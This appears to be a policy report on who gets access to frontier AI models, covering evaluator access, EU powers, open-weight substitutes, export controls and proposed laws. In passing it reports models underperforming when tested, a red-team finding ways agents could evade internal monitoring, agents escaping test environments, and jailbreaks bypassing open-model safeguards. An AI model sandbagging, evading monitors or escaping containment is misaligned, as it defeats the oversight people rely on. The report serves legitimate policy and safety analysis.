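Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Over the ordinary API, a classifier may block every question, so the evaluator learns that the classifier works but not what the model can do. A version without safeguards answers the questions, but badly. The model may lack the skill, or it may be underperforming because it has detected that it is being tested. Training it briefly on similar questions can help distinguish the two, since a model should recover a hidden skill faster than it could learn a new one. However, even full access to the model would not show whether the company's own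 staff had bypassed the safeguards.

Two reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, show how much more outside researchers can learn with internal access. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026), one researcher from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents working inside the company. They found several ways an agent could escape notice. They also learned that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. An API customer could not have discovered this. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI wrote that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

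The other review concerned Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and concluded from them that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore be too confident, and readers of METR's review still can't judge by how much because they can't see the examples.

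Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a detailed account of how monitoring fails could teach people, or future models, to evade it. But the company that benefits from secrecy usually decides what is secret. Stan (2026) reported in October 2026, in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over evaluators' publications, out of concern for trade secrets. Evaluators may lose access if they refuse such terms, and may have to leave out their most useful finding if they accept. METR's willingness to criticise both companies shows that the terms don't always silence an evaluator.

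A university that lets a company veto its evaluation findings may also need an export licence before some foreign students can work on the project. NSDD-189 is based on the assumption that researchers will share their results, and Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021) warns that restricted research can lose its exemption from the deemed-export rule.

### The European right of access

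The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, doesn't have to accept a developer's terms. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If those aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a provider that refuses.

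By early December there was no public report of an evaluation under Article 92. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month, which would be the first serious test of the Commission's powers. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, European officials could inspect models on sale but not the stronger ones that developers keep for internal use.

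The EU's Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, covers access for independent evaluators. RUSI complains that it asks for "appropriate access" without defining it, though the code does say that, for models on the market, signatories should offer evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This corresponds roughly to the second row and part of the third in the table above. But words such as "adequate" leave the company to decide how many evaluators to admit and for how long. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. An evaluator without legal powers may therefore get access sooner, on terms the developer can change.

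### Universities at a distance

Academics once built many of the leading AI systems. By 2024 companies produced nearly 90% of notable new models, according to Stanford's AI Index. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities now struggle to examine, reproduce or challenge the systems their research depends on.

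Part of the gap is computing power. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that they typically had one to eight graphics chips at a time. With careful tuning, the team retrained a small, billion-parameter language model on four chips in 18 days. Its original developers had used 64 chips for three days. Academics can therefore study small models in detail, but some behaviour appears only in large ones. Princeton bought 300 H100 chips for its language-model research, a tiny fraction of the number in xAI's Memphis cluster.

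Public programmes have narrowed this gap for some projects. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100. Many teams share it, but a single team with the whole machine could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks if it used the chips as efficiently as DeepSeek used its own. The American pilot for a National AI Research Resource, launched in January 2024, has given hundreds of projects time on public and donated machines.

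More chips don't give researchers access to closed models. Developers gave the American pilot a small amount of free access to theirs. Anthropic, for example, initially offered Claude to ten researchers working on climate change. Experiments run through an API are also hard to repeat, because the provider can change or retire the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that about 100 papers had used. After researchers objected, it agreed to keep the model available to them.

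Chesterman and Loy suggest that universities stop competing at the frontier and act as independent judges of the knowledge that AI produces. Academics have the skills for this and can afford the chips it requires. But they would depend on companies for access to whatever they are judging, unless a law such as the AI Act lets a public body send them to inspect it.

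## What excluded countries and firms can do instead

A bank, ministry or laboratory that loses access to a frontier model has to do the same work with something else. The harm depends mostly on how well the replacement does that work.

### A simple model of leverage

Let *F* be what the frontier model is worth to a user each month, *S* the monthly value of the best substitute the user can still get, and *T* the number of months the cut-off lasts. The user then loses

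(*F* − *S*) × *T*.

The controller loses *R* × *T* + *D*, where *R* is the revenue it gives up each month for *T* months, and *D* is the business it permanently loses because of damaged trust.

The numbers in this example are invented. A bank gets €10 million of value a month from a frontier model. A substitute three months behind would give it €9 million a month, and one twelve months behind would give it €5 million. If the cut-off lasts six months, the bank loses €6 million with the newer substitute and €30 million with the older one. The controller gives up €2 million a month in fees and €10 million in later business, a total of €22 million.

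Now suppose the controller will leave the bank's access alone if the bank does something that costs it €15 million, such as dropping a profitable client. The bank should refuse if it has the newer substitute, because giving in would cost more than doing without the model, but it should give in if it has only the older one. Cutting off access would cost the controller €22 million in either case, so it would be spending €22 million to inflict €6 million of damage on a bank with the newer substitute. A company would rarely do that, but a government might, since the developer would bear the loss.

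The formula leaves out the cost of switching. If moving its software costs the bank €3 million, an 18-day cut-off like the one in June 2026 would cost it about €3.6 million in total if it switched and €6 million if it waited. Waiting is cheaper if the cut-off lasts less than ten days. *F* also depends on who else has the model. For example, a security team may manage well with an older model until attackers get the new one.

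The available substitutes also depend on how broad the order is. In June, customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Most of them probably lost little, since Fable had been on sale for only three days, although Legion LegalTech called the harm to its business existential. An order covering every American developer would leave foreigners with open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. The harm Washington can threaten is therefore roughly limited by how far those models lag behind American ones.

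### How far behind the substitutes are

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026. Raschka counts the days since a closed model on public sale first matched or beat the open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and another 29 days had passed by December 3, when the best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a country that refused to use Chinese models such as K3.1 Pro would be about three months further behind.

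"Matched or beaten" makes the open models look slightly better than they are. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, which was 71 days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. That shows only that Llama outscored every model released before GPT-4o. By the composite score of the research firm SemiAnalysis, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek's V3 that December, seven months after GPT-4o launched.

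The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the gap a user would notice on a new problem.

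In cybersecurity, the gap in October was six to seven months, wider than Raschka's figure. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, with earlier closed models on the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking-related tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the two leading closed models scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch counted the months back from October, not from GLM-5.3's release, and warned that some scores rest on only a few tests.

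In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, Britain's AI Security Institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders. The testers didn't try to tune the open models for these tasks, so the results may slightly understate those models' abilities. The US government's testing unit, CAISI (2026), rated GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from February on cyber skills and with one from December 2025 overall.

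| Measured by | Date | Open-weight model | Lag | Compared on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Hacking tasks and simulated networks |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months; about 6 | Cyber skills; overall ability |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Index of cyber tests |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Index of general tests |

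These figures don't show a steady trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, while AISI's cyber gap had narrowed from a range of six to ten months in 2025. Months are also a rough guide to *F* − *S*. The Epoch AI data behind the four-month average show an eight-point gap on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI roughly eight months.

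All these measurements of the lag start when a closed model goes on sale. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have far better models internally than Z.ai or Moonshot, and that they spend months testing before a release while the Chinese companies keep improving their own models. The lag from public release is still the right measure for a customer worried about being cut off, since customers can't lose access to a model they could never buy. A defence ministry comparing its own position with Washington's should assume a longer lag.

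### Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic restored Fable 5, and said it performed nearly as well as Fable (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). On Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on July 27. That put it at the level of late April, before Fable existed, but it was still good enough for a great many customers.

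So many signed up that Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own chips. This way, a developer with too few chips can still reach customers it can't serve itself.

Kimi K3's weights are a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Downloading them over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours. The files use between four and five bits per parameter, so they would fit in the memory of twelve Nvidia H200 chips, whereas an eight-bit version would need twenty. At $32,000 each, twelve chips cost about $384,000, not including servers and the extra memory needed to answer users. A medium-sized bank can afford this, and a cloud company can spread the cost over many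 customers.

K3 alarmed people in the United States. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes an argument in Silicon Valley over whether to prohibit Chinese open models. According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials suggested that export controls and other restrictions were coming in retaliation for alleged distillation, and the industry campaigned against them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, warned that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism". OpenAI has a commercial interest in the debate because it sells closed models, but his warning points to a real problem, which is how developers would pay for the next model if everyone could copy the last one.

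A ban would mostly have hurt American firms. It could have stopped a start-up in California from building on K3, which would have raised that start-up's costs, but it could not have stopped one in Jakarta.

### What controls can still reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The developer stops being one once the weights are public, because its classifiers, monitoring and bans don't work on private copies. A published model may still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

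*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which simple techniques that failed against Claude got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison. In June it had forecast that attackers would have a model comparable to Mythos Preview between December 2026 and June 2027, but on September 29 Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models had "now arrived". That claim may have been slightly premature, since Epoch's index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview.

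An older model can also do serious damage. Software makers often publish a fix in their source code before users receive the update. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Restricting access to Mythos 5 would not have prevented this, because the test used a different model.

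A government could intervene most effectively before a model's weights are published, and for the leading open models, Beijing decides whether to allow publication. Webster notes that observers have been predicting a Chinese clampdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, while the releases have kept coming. Washington could control American developers' weights, but even the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published ones. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this exemption gave countries in the rule's middle tier a perverse incentive to turn to open models, because publication took the weights outside American control.

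Limits on computing power could also restrict access to AI. By Epoch's count, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving 18% for everyone else. A country with no chips gains little from freely available model weights. But running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, so a limit strict enough to keep a bank from getting twelve chips would also keep hospitals and universities from getting them.

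Governments could also act through the companies that host open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often the best placed to deal with misuse. A hosting company can screen requests to K3 as Anthropic screens requests to Claude, and a government can order it to drop the model. These measures work on customers who want convenience, but an intelligence service or a competent criminal group will run its own copy.

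Downloading a model ends one kind of dependence but may create another. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy, in which the money and influence came from everything sold around the product. A ministry that runs K3 on Alibaba's cloud, with Alibaba's engineers, has swapped one foreign supplier for another. If it runs K3 on its own chips, it depends on China only for the next version, but it also depends on the United States for replacement chips.

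### Building a national model

In *Sovereignty by Download*, an essay for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Rafal Rohozinski thinks governments should own models as well as use them. His best argument, which is about trust, is that a government that uses an American model to assess its exposure to American sanctions has handed over part of its statecraft. A company that checks its Chinese supply chain with a Chinese model has the same problem.

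Switzerland has gone furthest with open models. In September 2025 it released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters that covers more than 1,000 languages, along with its training data and code. A public consortium trained it on a national supercomputer that relied on Nvidia chips. Apertus is well behind frontier models, but the Swiss can inspect all of it and nobody can withdraw it.

Other countries have promised money. Britain set aside up to £500 million in 2025 for a Sovereign AI Unit, and a group of British companies now plans what it calls a fully sovereign frontier model. Canada's 2024 budget provided C$2 billion for computing over five years. Rohozinski contrasts this with the €109 billion France announced in February 2025, but most of the French total was private investment, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from Brookfield, a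 Canadian company. By his figures, the five largest American cloud companies planned to spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026, about a thousand times the British fund.

In the leverage model, a national AI model raises *S* only if it is better than what the country could download for free. A British model twelve months behind the frontier would add little while a Chinese one three months behind is free. The British model would become valuable if Beijing stopped the releases, or for work in which ministers won't trust Chinese weights. This insurance is expensive because the model must be updated continually to keep it from falling further behind. Adapting an open model costs much less. Researchers in Montreal trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on 20 African languages without having to build the original.

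### Pooling with allies

Europe already shares large computers. Jupiter, in the German town of Jülich, opened in September 2025 and cost about €500 million, split between the EU and Germany. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100. Many research projects share it, but if one team had the whole machine and used it as efficiently as DeepSeek used its own chips, that team could train a model like V3 in five days. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the American and Chinese rules, would take about five months.

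The EU's larger plan is for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund announced in February 2025. Each would have half as many chips as xAI had in Memphis that year. By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in the gigafactories from 16 countries. The response shows enthusiasm but also the difficulty of pooling money, because governments have to agree on which country gets the machine and whose researchers use it first. In 2026 the Commission added a package on technological dependence.

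Pooling doesn't remove the American chokepoint, because the chips are Nvidia's and the US foreign direct product rule applies to them wherever they are made. Withholding chips would take effect more slowly than an order against a hosted model, though, because installed machines keep running. Europe could also withhold ASML's lithography machines in return.

### Guarantees from suppliers

Some countries may do better by bargaining. In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht proposes that American allies offer cheap energy and good terms to American companies that build data centres on their territory, in return for a contractual right to frontier models. If the company breaks the contract, the host can turn off the power and leave it with an expensive data centre it can't run. Washington will face angry American investors if it orders a cut-off.

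Such a deal would do more to make a cutoff hurt the controller than to protect the user. A contract can't oblige a company to break American law, and Anthropic complied with the June order within hours. The host can't count on the American investors either, since the findings that led to the order came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor. The deal would work best against a developer that wanted to drop foreign customers for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of chips.

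In April 2025, Microsoft promised to fight any suspension of its European cloud services in court, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. It also promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the right to use them if it had to stop providing the services. The code would be useful in a long dispute. The promise to litigate depends on a court acting quickly, and the June order was over before any judge had ruled on it. Neither promise covers models that Microsoft resells but doesn't own.

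Europeans soon had reason to question such assurances. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, whom the United States had sanctioned, had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software.

Companies can protect themselves more easily than states can. A firm that writes its software so that it can change models in a day, and keeps an open-weight model ready as a fallback, can switch more easily if it loses access to its main model. One benefit of open weights that AISI lists is that a provider can't alter or retire the model users build on. The firm needs to test the fallback regularly, because a prompt that works well on Claude may work badly on Kimi.

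### What allies did after the June shutdown

Some European lawmakers complained about an American "kill switch". Britain's AI Security Institute, which had lost access along with everyone else, published a comparison of open and closed models in July. The results showed British organisations roughly how long they had to prepare before today's best AI hacking capabilities became available without safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre had already urged them to improve their basic defences.

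While the Commerce Department's order was still in force, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could restrict these capabilities to well-meaning users. If he is right, American cyber officials had signed a statement that undercut the reason for the order.

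The essay *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the order's withdrawal shows such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. Their availability may have contributed to the withdrawal, but Lutnick also got what he wanted from Anthropic. Later tests support the argument better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. Even if Lutnick had kept every foreigner away from Mythos 5, they could have downloaded a rough equivalent 145 days after his letter.

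The damage to trust is harder to measure. CSIS expected the countries restricted by the Diffusion Rule to respond with a "slow, deliberate, and accumulative drift" away from American control, not open rebellion. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose, may reflect this drift. An article on Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models rose there from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But OpenRouter's customers already tend to compare models, and low prices would attract them regardless of US policy. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

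### Will access become scarce?

Leicht wrote his essay in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview and before the export order. He predicted that security fears, a chip shortage and US government interest would make frontier access scarce and selective. A new model would go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, and then to companies that passed strict identity checks. Everyone else would get limited products, and could use the model without restrictions only once its successor had begun the same staged release.

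Several forms of early or restricted access to frontier models appeared within months. Executive Order 14409 gave the government an early look, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to partners at the government's request. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that even Z.ai, an open-weight company, at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments.

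But the public has gained access sooner than Leicht expected. It waited about two weeks each for GPT-5.6 and Gemini, and ordinary API customers got Fable 5 on its first day. Those customers didn't get its full cybersecurity capabilities, so Leicht was more accurate about dangerous capabilities than about general ones.

The opposing view is that competition will keep access open, because a company that makes customers wait loses them to one that doesn't. Kimi K3 lends this some support. Mozilla found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. Leicht replies that prices fall for last year's abilities, but a firm whose rivals have the newest model needs it too, and each extra user takes up chips that the developer could use for someone else. Moonshot's suspension of subscriptions supports his point about chips, though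 other companies could then use the published weights to meet the demand.

Judging by the evidence from 2026, competition limits how long a company or government can withhold a capability more than it limits their control over who gets it first. A wait of three to seven months does little harm to most work, but it is a long time for defenders if their attackers already have the better model.

That limit depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish and keep up. If American developers' new defences against distillation work and the tighter chip rules hold, the lag should grow during 2027, and being cut off should do more harm. Competition also doesn't give outsiders access to models that developers keep to themselves, such as the ones that found the encryption weaknesses. None of the measured lags include those models.

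## Rules that would make access decisions accountable

A bank that loses a frontier model may find a substitute without ever learning why it lost the first one. Whether it could have challenged the decision depends on five things:

- published criteria, so that applicants know in advance what they have to show;
- stated reasons, so that someone who is refused can spot a mistake;
- a time limit for answering an application or renewing a restriction;
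- an appeal to someone independent of whoever made the decision;
- a legal basis, meaning a law or contract that gives the decision-maker this power.

| Decision | Published criteria | Stated reasons | Time limit | Independent appeal | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vetted security tiers | Mostly | No general duty to give them | Targets for the lower two tiers | No | Contract |
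| US pre-release review | No | No | 30 days for the government's access, none for the partner stage | No | Executive order, no statute |
| June 2026 export order | No | Legal grounds, in a private letter | No | Very limited | Statute, but a disputed reading of it |
| China's draft catalogue | For what needs a licence, not for who gets one | Yes, on paper | 45 working days over two reviews | On paper | Trade regulations; the draft isn't in force |
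| EU AI Act | Yes, in broad terms | Yes | Deadlines for each request, no expiry date for a restriction | Yes, the EU courts | Legislation |

China's draft does better on accountability than the June order. Chinese law requires officials who refuse a licence to explain why, and it lets the applicant sue, though in courts that answer to the Communist Party. The US Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but it has little chance of getting a judge to reconsider the evidence. Londono (2026) complains in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

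The tests measure procedure, so a harsh policy can pass them and a sensible emergency measure can fail. They are also a weak guide to rules that nobody has used. The EU does best on these tests, but there is no public record of the Commission restricting a model under the Act.

The easiest improvement would be for companies to let users appeal access decisions to an outside body. EU law already lets social media users appeal account suspensions to a certified outside body, although its rulings don't bind the platform. A similar body could hear complaints from security researchers who fail an identity check.

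### Are model weights speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before someone speaks. If publishing model weights counts as speech under the First Amendment, a law requiring a licence to publish them would be hard to defend.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights differ from source code, such as the encryption program in *Bernstein*, because they work mainly as instructions for machines. Some researchers study weights to learn how a model works, but most people download them to run the model.

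Others start from what a model produces. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on two doctrines. Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and companies have a right to editorial control, which Barthold says they exercise when they choose a model's training data, aims and guardrails. The first could matter for Chinese models. Moonshot has no First Amendment rights because it is a foreign company operating abroad, but an American who wants to download its Kimi K3 model does.

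Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* objects that a model's answers are hard to treat as messages from one person to another. For example, ChatGPT might name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. But the essay accepts that a law on AI systems, weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York treated a program for decrypting DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the law targeted what the program did. A court could reason the same way about weights that let anyone attack a power grid.

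In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. There is a good practical reason to agree. If Congress left the protections out and a court later held that weights were speech, the licensing system could collapse just when officials needed it to stop a dangerous release. Including protections that turned out to be legally unnecessary would slow the government somewhat and make it justify itself more often.

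The best-known protections of this kind come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema operator had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court required three things of such a system:

1. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected.
2. The censor may block it before a court rules only for a short, fixed period.
3. The court must decide promptly.

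The Supreme Court has since waived *Freedman*'s requirements for permit rules that don't depend on what people say, such as those for events in public parks. The government would argue that a rule based on a model's hacking ability is one of these. But *Freedman*'s approach suits model weights well, because nobody can recall them after publication, and a short block gives a judge time to rule before then.

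### The Anthropic bill

Two proposals would give the US government an explicit power to block a model. Anthropic had been circulating one of them in Congress when Politico published it on October 16, 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), that proposal would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

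Anthropic's draft bill would give a judge the power to block a model. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

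The main drawback of going to court first is delay, and the strongest objection rests on it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft by saying that the company wants courts to act as quickly in these cases as they can in workplace-safety emergencies, and that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that officials must be able to take a model down first and argue later, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. In workplace-safety emergencies, a judge can issue a temporary order without first hearing the other side. If the bill allowed the same, going to court might delay a block by only hours, but officials would still need evidence.

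Much of that evidence would have to come from evaluators whom the developer may pay. These evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. Weak audits would leave Commerce with little evidence to present to a judge.

Anthropic was the target of the June order, so it has an interest in making such orders harder to issue. It isn't clear that its bill would make them harder. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino says the new power "doesn't replace" export controls. If he is right, the Commerce Secretary could skip the court and send another letter. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws.

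### The FRONTIER Act

The main competing bill's sponsors are led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House referred it to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill uses the same figures to define a catastrophe, 50 people or $1 billion, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce act without asking a court.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides this power into two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show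 that adequate evidence supported it.

A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issue a final order. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, justify any redactions, and send Congress every order within three days.

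This procedure would be fast, and it does well on reasons, time limits and legal basis, but it lacks an independent appeal at the first stage. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer, and no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. A provisional order of that length would have ended before a judge could examine the evidence, and the Secretary wouldn't have had to publish it while it was in force.

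Congress could let a judge review a provisional order within a week. The Secretary could still stop a dangerous model immediately, as Mowshowitz wants, but could no longer keep a model offline for 45 days on a weak case.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way. But officials could avoid the clause by giving a different reason. In a June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A developer facing a similar letter would have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

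The bill would expand the government's powers in two ways compared with June. The Secretary could restrict how a company develops a model or uses it internally, which matters if the most dangerous models never go on sale. An order would also normally cover later models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs, so a developer couldn't escape it through distillation. A foreign developer beyond the reach of American courts could ignore the rule on later models.

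Unlike the Anthropic bill, the FRONTIER Act would require outside evaluators to be licensed. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, only the largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator could see unredacted records at any time. The Center for American Progress calls the bill an early attempt to address the problem, and also wants Congress to consider a power to override restrictions on models.

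### Tiers run by an outside body

Emergency orders don't settle who should have access to a powerful model in normal times. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of AI systems: learning, exploration and full-scale frontier AI. Anyone could use systems in the first tier, even anonymously, and download their weights. The second would require more identification as capability rose. The third would be open only to vetted organisations, with full logging and no public weights.

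A system's tier would depend on four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. If these indicated different tiers, the highest would apply. A tutoring program for schools would normally belong in the first tier, but if it could act for long periods with authority over outside systems, its autonomy would move it towards the third, whatever its developer called it.

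Toh and Jain weigh three ways of assigning the tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody checks them. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which is "authoritative but slow and coarse". Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, with an international standards body publishing the criteria. The evaluation body would then hold much of the power to refuse access.

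This would take control of the eligibility rules away from the company that profits from them. But a system that hadn't yet demonstrated its safety would get the narrowest access its tier allowed or move up a tier, so testing by the body might delay a new model. Users of the top tier would also have to give up some privacy, because their activity would be recorded.

The strongest objection is that models strong enough for the top tier are already public. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated attacks, and anyone can download it. A British institute could put both models in the top tier, but it could enforce that decision only against companies that host them. Criminals could avoid the restriction by running their own copy of Kimi, while a careful hospital would still have to apply for access.

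### An allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would check each country's AI regulation. Countries without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models in a joint project with private companies, at heavily guarded sites.

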